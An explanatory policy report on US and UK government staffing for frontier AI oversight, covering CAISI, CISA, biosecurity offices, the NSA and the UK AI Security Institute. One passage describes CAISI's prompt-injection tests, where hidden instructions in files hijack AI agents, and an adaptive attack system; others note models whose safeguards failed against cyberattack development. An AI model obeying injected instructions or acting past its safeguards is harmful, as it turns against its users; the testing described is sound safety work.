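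It is harder to check how many of the staff involved understood AI. Mythos was mainly a danger to computer networks and banks, and a cyber official or banking regulator who had never trained a model could be more useful there than an AI researcher. But judging how much a jailbreak matters, or whether other models can already do the same thing, requires people who know frontier AI well.

Ball was describing a group he had left the previous summer. He presumably still knew people in it, but he no longer took part in its discussions. He was also about to join OpenAI to lead a team working on its frontier AI policy, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI wanted a civilian agency to evaluate models instead of the NSA, and Ball's complaint about a small, secretive group supports that position.

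Still, he had criticized the order for the same reasons when Trump signed it, two weeks before announcing the job. He said he didn't blame the officials, and he thought policy might look very different within three months. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reported that in July a senior administration official and an adviser publicly attacked his views on regulation.

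### Whether a small group made worse decisions

Ball worries about secrecy as well as workload. He thinks of a society as a huge number of people working on a problem in parallel, and a few officials who decide in private lose most of that help. In his view, they consider too few options and hear from too few outsiders, then make up policy as events force them to and reverse it when they discover what they missed.

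In May, officials discussed options ranging from drug-style approval to simple early access, with possible review periods of 14, 30 and 90 days, so the record doesn't support the claim that they considered too few. They also changed their minds about who should be in charge. Sources in The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* described a version of the order in which Cairncross would design the voluntary framework, but the signed order gave that job to Treasury, the NSA and CISA. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that the White House lacked a reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI, and the canceled signing supports their argument.

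In June, Lutnick's first letter covered every foreign person in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Two weeks later he found a narrower option that exempted those employees and trusted partners. Perhaps that option took two weeks to negotiate. But a reviewer from another department could have asked on the first day whether Anthropic could tell foreign users from Americans, and what would happen if it couldn't.

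Officials consulted outsiders, but mostly the companies they were considering overseeing. They briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans in the spring, and Fall and Cairncross both held technical meetings in June. The wider industry got the draft order less than two days before the planned signing. An industry source told Axios that it was unclear what expertise Treasury had in finding software flaws, which is normally work for CISA and the standards institute. Ball said that senior people were reinventing ideas from the administration's own Action Plan, such as building technical skill inside the government and using outside evaluators, apparently without knowing they were in it.

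The administration improvised a good deal. Treasury went from a minor role in AI policy to a leading one within weeks, and Commerce, which had a marginal role in the June order, became central in ten days. It is less clear that a shortage of staff was the cause. The departments that review export licenses already had reviewers, but Commerce didn't consult them because it didn't have to. A larger AI staff could have changed the letter only if Lutnick had been required to consult them or had wanted to.

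The reversals had several causes. Trump had revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, but by May his own aides were preparing to test models before release, as that order had asked companies to do. Mythos explains much of that change because it made the danger look real. The canceled signing had a political cause. Commerce withdrew the export controls after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, so an official could describe them as a threat that worked, while Anthropic called them a misunderstanding. The controls cut off customers around the world from a product they were using, some of them for ordinary business unrelated to hacking.

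Small groups have advantages in an emergency. Trump signed the order less than seven weeks after Wiles met Amodei, even with the canceled ceremony in between, while the Action Plan, which was not binding, took six months. Secrecy also matters with undiscovered software vulnerabilities, because a public test could show attackers where to look. Ball himself calls the NSA's cyber experts excellent. But the small circle did not keep its policy plans secret. Axios published details of the May order before the planned signing, and Frazier and Rozenshtein analyzed a leaked draft.

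The group was also divided, despite its small size. Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. Their quarrel got worse after the export controls. Twenty people spread across eight or more offices can disagree as badly as 200, and when the president settles disputes himself, whoever speaks to him last has an advantage.

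Politics explains some of these events better than staffing does. The White House had a faction around Bessent that took the risks seriously and another that wanted as little regulation as possible. Outside the White House, Steve Bannon and more than 60 figures from Trump's movement were asking for mandatory testing. The think tank CSIS, in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, interpreted the signed order as a win for those who want to develop AI fast. A team of 200 experts could have given Trump a better estimate of what a 90-day review would cost American companies, but it could not have made him favor regulation or stopped Sacks from calling him.

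## The US government's model-testing center

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the testing center Kessler pointed to when Congress asked who had analyzed Anthropic's models. Its staff are the main group of American civil servants who work full-time on frontier AI. They seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company had to turn it off, according to Transformer, but their results had little influence on the decision. No law requires anyone in the government or at the AI companies to take their findings into account.

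### Three names in three years

The Biden administration founded the center in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. After President Trump told agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence," it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

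The center's work has changed less than its name. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* points out that the center kept testing models, even though early in Trump's term it looked likely to shift from safety to speeding up AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is now to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It also studies foreign models, looks for hidden backdoors in them, and helps companies write voluntary standards. A newer duty is to represent the United States abroad against foreign rules that would burden American companies.

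The center already had many duties for a small office, and the AI Action Plan added more. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, the plan gave the center 17 tasks.

### About $10 million a year

Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in fiscal 2024 and has kept to that figure since. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, identifies a second source of money, the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies upgrade their computer systems. The fund announced another $10 million in July 2024, and agencies usually have to repay such money within five years. By November 2025 NIST had received almost 60% of it and repaid 20%, but Egan and colleagues could not tell whether the repayments were coming out of the center's own $10 million.

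The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the center to grow, spreads the loan over two years and estimates a working budget of about $15 million for fiscal 2026. Comparisons with Britain differ because some use this figure and others use $10 million. The Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, said the center gets about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which fits the $10 million figure. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the funding, which fits $15 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

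Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, including $10 million for the center, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members asked for more. IFP puts the administration's fiscal 2027 request for the center at $27 million, and NIST budget slides (2026) show a rise from $11 million to $28 million. Congress has to approve any increase, and some outside proposals call for much larger ones.

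### What the 2025 cuts did

In February 2025 the new administration began dismissing probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires and have fewer protections than other civil servants. The institute looked vulnerable because it was barely a year old. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to fire up to about 500 people, though officials had not made a final decision. Lawfare put the planned number at 497. Axios wrote that the cuts meant the AI Safety Institute "is gutted."

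In early March, NIST fired far fewer people than the planned 497. It dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of them in the offices that handled subsidies for chip factories, according to Axios (2025) and Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025). Axios also reported that none of the 73 were technical staff. The other 31 worked in the rest of NIST, which has several large laboratories. Neither outlet said how many of them worked at the AI institute, but it can't have lost more than 31 people in that round, and if Axios was right, it lost no engineers or scientists.

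A second round came during the government shutdown that October. Axios reported that the Commerce Department laid off about 600 people, including some at NIST, before a judge temporarily blocked the firings. That total doesn't show how many worked on AI either. Some people may also have left because they feared dismissal, and a count of firings would not include them.

### How many people work there

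CAISI does not publish its headcount. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and the British institute says it has over 100 technical staff. Dividing 100 by three gives about 33 staff at CAISI, but this estimate is rough because "over 100" is a minimum and the comparison may have included British support staff.

The center's budget offers another way to estimate its staff size. IFP puts the cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, while Egan and colleagues use $342,000. Both groups also drew up sample budgets for a larger center, which show how much might go to computing, contracts and other costs.

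| Starting figure | Assumption | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 British technical staff | Britain has exactly three times as many | 33 |
| $15 million a year | All the money pays for staff | 43 |
| $15 million a year | IFP's division between staff and other costs | 33 |
| $15 million a year | Egan and colleagues' division | 25 |
| $10 million a year | IFP's division, without the loan | 22 |

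The center therefore probably paid between 20 and 45 people from its own budget in mid-2026, and about 30 is a reasonable middle guess. The two results of 33 agree partly by luck. Both cost estimates assume salaries near the top of the federal scale, so the center could afford more people if it pays less on average. Staff have left since then, according to ABC News.

Officials from other agencies can also work on tests. The center chairs a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which draws experts from the Pentagon, the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* says the task force has kept expanding under the center's new leadership. Most of these experts presumably have other jobs, so they are adjacent staff, but a weapons scientist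 who helps for two weeks may contribute something that no one at the center could.

### Two directors in one spring

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the center, then dropped him within days. According to Transformer, the White House stepped in four days into his tenure, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. A Commerce official told The Daily Signal only that the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still being onboarded (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

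His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned on July 20 after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary and expected to name a successor in the coming weeks. Arvind Raman, who had been director of NIST for less than a month, also became acting director of the center. He still held both jobs in early November.

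Raman oversees an institute with a budget of more than $1 billion, so he can't give the center his full attention. He may be better placed than a junior director to find money for the center within NIST. But the center has had its own director for only about three months since April, a period when the White House was deciding who should test models and what companies would have to hand over.

Technical leadership seems to have been steadier. Paul Christiano was still the head of AI safety in July. He previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as their developers intend. Transformer reported that many people consider the center's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

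### Six teams and the people they want

NIST describes six small teams at the center. With an estimated 30 people in total, the teams would average five people each, or fewer if some staff only manage.

| Team | Main work |
|---|---|
| Frontier Assessment | Measures the general abilities of American and foreign models, tests models before release and briefs officials |
| Cyber | Tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws |
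| Chem/Bio | Tests models for chemical and biological abilities, including the design of molecules |
| Agent Security | Attacks AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to see whether an outsider can take them over |
| Applied Systems | Studies how AI performs in real workplaces and checks whether common tests measure what they should |
| Partnerships | Manages agreements with companies and writes guidelines |

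Four of the teams do most of the work related to dangerous abilities. The Partnerships team makes that work possible because the testers would have no early access without its agreements.

The center advertised on the federal job site USAJOBS for a member of technical staff for Frontier Assessment, who would build tests, run experiments, track AI progress abroad and explain the results to officials. It also advertised for someone to evaluate models trained on biological data, and for a cyber specialist who could relate test results to the methods real attackers use. NIST advertised under a special authority to hire directly for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates.

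The Frontier Assessment job is officially an IT specialist post, so applicants must show experience of "customer service" and can't use a degree to meet the requirements. Someone with a new PhD in machine learning would need other evidence that they qualify. The appointment can last up to four years. New employees may first have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them is in the public interest.

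In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed a salary of $120,579 to $195,200 for an AI research scientist in Washington or San Francisco. IFP argues that the center would have to pay its senior researchers more than the top of the normal federal scale to compete with industry. By the end of September 2026, however, none of the center's six teams was hiring.

### More than 40 evaluations

By May 5, 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gave that figure and announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in 2024 and had since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities.

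The agreements let the center test a model before and after its release and do research with the company. Developers often hand over a version with weaker safeguards or none, because safeguards may block an answer about nerve agents that the model could otherwise give. The testers can also try to break the safeguards of the normal version, which a company's terms of service would usually forbid. According to slides from NIST (2026), they share their findings with the developer in confidence so that it can fix problems before releasing the model.

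IFP explains that evaluators still have to read hundreds of pages of the model's working after the tests have run. They need to check whether the model got a right answer by trying every possibility, or a wrong one because the question was badly written.

Some of the center's best-documented work concerns AI agents. For one set of tests, staff built an imitation of Google's office software, including email and documents, and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They could then hide malicious instructions in a file and see whether an agent followed those instructions instead of the user's. Later they built a system that tries many attacks, keeps the ones that work best and varies them. NIST says ordinary security tests often make models look safer than they are, because a real attacker would adapt in the same way. In tests with this system, Chinese models were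 much easier to hijack than American ones.

The center has also assessed Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro it tested in April 2026. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, so testers need no agreement with the company. In July, CAISI and the British institute jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop ways to attack computer systems.

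The total of 40 evaluations works out to about 16 a year over the two and a half years since the center's founding, but it is hard to interpret because NIST did not say what counts as one evaluation. A quick check of a downloaded model and a long study of an unreleased one may each count once.

### A chemistry test, step by step

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests and data for AI developers, released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the center. A benchmark is a standardized test for comparing models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how DualChem works.

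The researchers wanted to know how much a model could help a novice with chemistry that has both good and harmful uses, and whether models take the danger into account. Earlier tests had mostly used openly harmful requests. DualChem uses realistic questions, such as how to make a protein, whose purpose is ambiguous because the same process can produce a useful material or a harmful one. The government chose chemistry as the subject.

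Experts assembled 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesizing molecules, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed the questions. Scale keeps them private because a model trained on them could score well by reproducing memorized answers.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. It also compared the models' judgments of how dangerous each question was with those of human experts.

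Models typically answered about half the questions accurately, and the best reached about 67%. Their assessments of danger often differed from the experts'. They usually answered even the questions they identified as having a possible harmful use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

The results don't establish how much real danger the models pose. A correct answer is only part of what someone needs to make a chemical weapon, and the reported scores measure how models answer questions, not whether novices could do the chemistry. The scores also don't show how much a novice could have learned from a textbook or a search engine. A low refusal rate is not always a fault, because answering an ambiguous question may be the right choice. Keeping the questions private protects the test but makes it harder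 for outsiders to check. Scale has a commercial interest in the method and says it could build similar tests in any field the government wants.

The center is still working out how to measure this kind of help, which testers call uplift. It has published a NIST draft on evaluating uplift and is taking public comments until February 2027.

DualChem shows how a small office can do more with a partner's help. Scale supplied much of the labor, and the center contributed its knowledge of the risks. But the first benchmark appeared 20 months after the partners announced their agreement in February 2025, and most of the models it now has to test did not exist when the work began.

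### Why an annual total can mislead

*The numbers in this example are invented.* Suppose a testing center has 20 evaluators in four teams of five, and each team takes six weeks to test a model. Working all 52 weeks of the year, the four teams could complete about 35 tests in total. Holidays and training would reduce that to perhaps 30.

If companies release 24 important models in a year, the center seems to have more than enough staff to test them, but a company may offer a model only 30 days before release. That is the period in EO 14409's voluntary framework. Other agencies run the classified testing under that order, but 30 days is a fair guide to how much notice testers might get.

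Five evaluators need six weeks to test a model, so they would miss the 30-day window even if only one model arrived. Each test takes 30 person-weeks, so the center would need to assign seven people to finish in time. All 20 evaluators together can do about 86 person-weeks of work in that window. The table assumes that they can divide the work perfectly and have no other duties.

| Models arriving together | Person-weeks needed | Share of the work they can finish |
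|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 100% |
| 2 | 60 | 100% |
| 3 | 90 | 95% |
| 4 | 120 | 71% |
| 6 | 180 | 48% |

If two models arrive each month, the center can test all 24 that arrive in a year properly. If six arrive in one month, it can do less than half the work on them before release, and staff time that frees up three months later comes too late. Managers would then have to choose between testing a few of the models well and testing all six badly.

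The center's actual capacity could be higher or lower. Tests that staff have already automated may take two weeks instead of six, in which case the same 20 people could finish eight in the window. But evaluators have different skills. If only four of the 20 know how to judge a cyberattack and every new model needs a cyber test, the center can test only as many models as those four can handle.

Model releases come in clusters. In the early summer of 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Kimi K3 followed in July. The center was also losing its director and still had to work on its guidelines and the rest of its 17 tasks.

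### What the center can publish

On June 9, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while they put EO 14409 into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see. The month before, Commerce had removed a section of its website about the new testing agreements without explanation.

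Members of Congress from both parties took an interest in the center. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the office of Senator Budd, a Republican, praised it for showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones and for exposing security flaws. In an August 13 letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked for the reasons behind the publishing restriction, the missing web pages and the departures of Burns and Fall. He also asked how the department would measure the risks of Chinese models without a permanent director, and whether the center would keep testing them for Chinese government propaganda and censorship, as the AI Action Plan required. Press reports had said that its latest evaluations left out such findings.

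The center has published some work since the June order, so the Associated Press's November report that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad if taken literally. NIST lists several items from after the order: an assessment of GLM-5.2; the joint study of Kimi K3; work on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in August; advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing; and the draft on uplift. Scale released DualChem less than two weeks before the AP report.

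The two accounts are consistent if the restriction applies mainly to American companies' models. All the later model assessments on NIST's list cover Chinese models, and the other items are general guidance. When it was the AI Safety Institute, the center published a joint pre-deployment evaluation with its British counterpart, but nothing similar is listed after June. It's also possible that officials eased the pause after a few weeks, or that they approve each report separately. If Khanna is right about the missing propaganda findings, the public now learns less even from the assessments of Chinese models.

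Publishing a detailed report on an unreleased model could reveal trade secrets or show criminals which safeguards are weak, and companies might stop volunteering their models if they expected bad publicity. The center had always kept much of its work confidential, and most of its 40 evaluations probably never led to a public report. But a short summary could leave out the sensitive details. Without one, outside scientists can't check the center's methods, and Congress has less information for deciding whether the center deserves more money.

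### Moving closer to the White House

On October 12 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story, which did not name the officials. About six months earlier, according to a Commerce official, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center. The center's staff informally report to a White House office, an arrangement that seems to have followed from the plan to move the officials. Officially, the center still reports to the director of NIST.

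A White House official cited poor coordination with Commerce as the reason. The events of June support that argument, because the people deciding what to do about Anthropic's models seem to have made little use of the center's results. Testers who report to Kratsios and Cairncross might get their findings to the people making such decisions within hours. Some supporters also told the AP that the center could gain prominence and perhaps funding.

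Critics fear that officials could soften or withhold results that embarrass a favored company, or exaggerate bad results for a company they dislike. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that such institutions should have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who serve the public. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic makes the risk more immediate, because the center tests models from both Anthropic and its rivals. Companies might also be less willing to share unreleased models if political appointees could see the results first.

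The move also takes staff from the center. If the center has about 30 people, the three officials are a tenth of them, and they are senior and probably run teams or handle relations with companies. They could continue that work from the White House, but its offices are short of AI expertise and would have good reason to assign them other work.

However, the center had little protection when it still reported to NIST. During that time, the White House removed Burns in April, and the administration stopped the center's reports in June.

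## Biosecurity and cybersecurity staff in US agencies

CAISI has small biology and cyber teams, but test scores measure only what a model can do in a test. Someone must also judge whether that ability changes the threat. The people who can are mostly biologists and network defenders, nearly all of them adjacent staff, in agencies that had other duties long before frontier models existed.

In biology, for example, Microsoft researchers reported in October 2025 that they had used AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that existing detection systems missed, and had then fixed the gaps. A Washington Post article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, mentioned the work in August 2026. The number of designs that got past detection measures how the software performed. A biochemist would have to judge how many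 would be toxic if made, and how hard they would be to make. Experts told the Post that laboratory work is still a major barrier between a model's output and a real weapon, although automated labs could lower it. Scientists disagree about how serious the danger is and how soon it might arrive.

Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in software that controls water pumps. AI testers can confirm that the flaw is real, but a network defender would ask which utilities use the affected version, whether an outsider can reach it and how long a repair would take. In *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026), the policy researcher James Lewis describes local water utilities with about 12 employees, where "one guy does cybersecurity in his spare time." A comparable flaw would be more dangerous for such a utility than for a large bank with its own security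 team.

### The White House biosecurity team

By the end of President Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biosecurity, three former officials told the Post. No single agency is responsible for biosecurity, so the team coordinated the many agencies that deal with biological hazards. It also gave scientific advice to senior officials. The team shrank quickly after President Trump returned to office. Three former officials said that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

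The White House relied instead on a small, changing group. According to the former officials, its members at various times were an Air Force doctor, two CIA employees who knew little about the subject, a part-time member from the think tank RAND, and a junior fellow without a security clearance. A headcount could put the group at five, but that would be a poor measure of what they could do. Someone without a clearance can't read the intelligence on foreign weapons programs, for example.

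The White House also removed everyone from its Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, then revived the office when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. The office had 15 employees in 2024 and two in 2026, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). The Post's figure of 30 may include those 15, so adding the two could double-count people.

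The former officials link these losses to delays in policy. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had called for stronger biological safeguards. His administration also cast doubt on a 2024 policy meant to make sellers of genetic material screen their buyers, a step many experts consider a basic defense. Trump told officials to revise the policy by August 2025, but a year after that deadline they had not published a new version.

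A White House official told the Post that the administration had a "clear and ongoing" commitment to dealing with biological risks from AI and had been developing policy for over a year. The official called the Biden-era screening policy inadequate and technically limited, despite all the staff who had worked on it, and did not answer questions about the staff cuts.

The official has a point, because a staff of 30 can still write a weak policy. Even with the smaller staff, the administration recently issued new rules on research that makes pathogens more dangerous, though some scientists find them vague. The former officials spoke anonymously and may not be neutral, since the administration had dismantled their field. But several gave similar accounts, and the White House did not dispute the numbers. The missing screening policy is harder to dismiss, because the administration set the deadline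 itself. Officials might have missed it because they disagreed over the content, but the old team's job was to settle such disagreements between agencies.

By August, OpenAI had briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, and Politico had reported a new initiative involving the White House cyber office and a senior health official. Officials without their own biologists would have trouble questioning what a company tells them about its models. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) recommends restoring the White House's capacity before the next crisis.

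Biosecurity staff elsewhere in the government have also moved between offices. The Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) office for countering weapons of mass destruction shrank from 223 staff in September 2024 to 137 in March 2026. Congress has since divided the office's work among other parts of the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*. The administration now wants to move the office's center for tracking disease outbreaks into CISA, which is also short of staff.

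### A third of CISA's staff

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and helps the owners of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure protect theirs. The Congressional Research Service reports how many people worked at CISA and how many jobs it had money to fill.

| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 3,395 | People on board |
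| September 2025 | 3,178 | People on board |
| March 2026 | 2,285 | People on board |
| Fiscal 2025 | 3,732 | Funded positions |
| Fiscal 2027 | 2,865 | Funded positions the administration requested |

CISA lost 33% of its staff in 18 months. Press reports usually say that nearly 1,000 people have left since Trump returned to office. These figures don't show how many CISA employees work on frontier AI.

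The administration has promised to rebuild CISA while asking Congress to cut its positions, which confused members of Congress. It appears able to do both, because the request would eliminate 867 positions but still pay for 580 more people than CISA had in March. That is close to the roughly 600 jobs that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised in June to refill. Many of the cuts would therefore fall on vacant positions, and the agency would be permanently smaller than it was in 2024. Mullin also said CISA was "about half-staffed from what we need to be" (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). If he meant that literally, CISA needs about 4,500 people, far more than his department requested.

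About 250 new CISA hires were waiting for security clearances in September. If they all started and nobody else left, the agency would still have a quarter fewer people than in 2024.

Some of the people who left CISA had skills that its new work requires. The agency has lost its red team, the staff who attack networks to find weaknesses before criminals do, according to The Next Web's *Trump's FY27 budget would cut $700M from CISA and kill election security*. The June 2026 executive order gave CISA a part in the classified test of models' cyber abilities, and directed it to speed up the defense of federal networks and help local governments get AI security tools. In October, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the official who helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws was preparing to leave.

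In late August CISA stopped offering six kinds of free security assessment to infrastructure operators. It called the services redundant, but it was also short of staff. *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026) reports that acting director Nick Andersen wants new infrastructure advisers who can switch subjects from day to day. Generalists make sense for an agency with too few people, though they may know less about a water utility's pumps than the specialists they replace.

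Andersen is CISA's third acting director since Jen Easterly left at the end of the Biden administration. He took over in February 2026, when the Trump administration removed Madhu Gottumukkala. Trump had nominated Sean Plankey for the permanent job, but Plankey withdrew after waiting months for a Senate vote. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief at the software company Palantir.

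At his hearing on November 19, LoSapio promised senators a "gap analysis" of what the cuts had done (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). When Senator Elissa Slotkin asked whether he supported cutting 1,000 people, he said he couldn't comment from outside the agency (Gooding, 2026, *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears*). Two senators, one from each party, planned to block his nomination over remarks about the January 6 attack on the Capitol (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). An acting director can hire people and set priorities, but may find it harder than a confirmed director would to persuade Congress or good recruits that those priorities will last.

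### What is secret and what is merely unknown

The NSA keeps the number of its frontier AI staff secret. Its main office for the subject, formerly the AI Security Center, was renamed when the administration changed its terminology. The agency's undated page NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the office's work as protecting AI systems used by the military and its suppliers from theft and attack, but lists no staff number.

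Even a published headcount would not show how many people evaluate models' hacking ability, because protecting models from hackers is separate work. Horizon reports that the center works with CAISSI on evaluations and advises a group studying how to run commercial models on the most highly classified networks. The June memorandum on AI and national security gave the center more work, including attack exercises with AI companies and helping to vet their employees.

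The NSA also needs models to test. In August, Defense One (2026) reported that the agency was discussing access with developers while it helped set up the classified tests. According to ExecutiveGov, an NSA official would not say whether any company had let the agency use an unreleased model. Without that access, even a large team could test only released models.

Horizon found little public information on which Treasury office would run the new clearinghouse for software flaws or how many people worked there. One candidate is the Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection, which shares warnings with banks and coordinates the response when hackers attack them. Its staff know the financial sector well, but checking thousands of software flaws requires engineers. Treasury could hire them, borrow them or pay a contractor.

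The Energy Department's laboratories are the largest obvious source of scientists who could do classified testing, especially the three that work on nuclear weapons: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Energy Department labs were the first places to run frontier models in classified settings, according to Horizon. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, suggested the department as one possible place to judge whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

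A chemist at Livermore could probably interpret a model's answers about nerve agents better than most AI researchers could. But the chemist already has a job, and an agency would have to pay for the chemist's time. The June order didn't give the Energy Department a role in testing models, though the memorandum directed it to help build secure computing facilities and a "test range" for AI. LoSapio also wants the labs to help defend networks, so several agencies may ask for the same people.

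### Too few people, or people out of sight

Many outside experts think the government lacks the capacity to deal with frontier AI. Egan and colleagues wrote that a few companies hold most of the technical expertise and that the government is "playing catch-up." Lewis told Gizmodo that CISA no longer functions. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) similarly argues for rebuilding expertise.

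The government may also have plenty of capable staff whom the public can't see. The June order assigned testing of models' hacking abilities to a classified process around the time officials told CAISSI to pause its public reports, so the public could see less of the work just as the classified part was growing. Official personnel data can also miss people. The Congressional Research Service thinks the figures for DHS headquarters may have been too low since 2020, possibly because they leave out classified staff.

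Which of these is right probably depends on the task. Hidden experts could be running excellent tests at the NSA. But they can't do much for a water utility that has lost its free assessment, because someone has to visit the utility or answer its calls. They also can't make up for the missing rules on genetic material, because companies have to be able to read those rules. The evidence of a shortage is therefore strongest for biosecurity policy and for help to infrastructure operators, and weakest for classified testing.

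The government could clear up much of the uncertainty about testing without revealing secrets. It could publish a single rounded total for the people who work full-time on frontier AI at the NSA and the laboratories, along with how many unreleased models companies had offered and how many of those the testers had finished testing within the order's 30-day window. A high completion rate would suggest ample capacity, as long as companies had offered more than one or two models. The Energy Department's records of what other agencies pay its labs to do would show whether anyone was using the reserve.

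Staff movements are a rougher clue. In October the White House planned to take three senior officials from CAISSI rather than borrow experts from the NSA, which may mean the NSA had none to spare. But the White House may have wanted those three for their relations with companies, or for more control over the center.

In August, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to find out what CISA could no longer do after its staffing cuts, because so little was known about how the agency had replaced the lost expertise. The office was still deciding whether to take on the study, according to Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. The request did not cover the NSA, Treasury or the laboratories.

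## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain has one main office for overseeing frontier AI, the UK AI Security Institute, so its staff are easier to count than America's scattered ones. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, recalls the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind telling him at a 2023 Downing Street meeting that the pace of progress surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Sunak launched a research taskforce that June and announced the institute in November.

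In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security." In a letter to Parliament, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said it still had to consider dangers from the models themselves, as well as from people misusing them.

### How many people work there

Most sources give a staff figure of about 100, but it doesn't always cover the same people. The Star reports "roughly 100 employees." The AI Security Institute says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The parent department's accounts support the institute's version.

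| Date | Number | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 14 | Researchers in the taskforce | Government, answering an MP |
| February 2024 | Roughly 200 | The institute and the department's AI policy staff together | Government, answering an MP |
| May 2026 | Roughly 100 | Employees | The New York Times |
| July 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff | Department's accounts |
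| October 2026 | Over 100 | Technical experts | AI minister |

The July figure comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), and the October figure from Narayan's *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). The newspaper's figure is probably the technical count, mislabelled. The institute's total headcount must be higher. If it had one policy, operations or management employee for every two technical staff, it would employ about 150 people, but that ratio is only a guess. The technical count may also include some of the staff the institute has on secondment from elsewhere.

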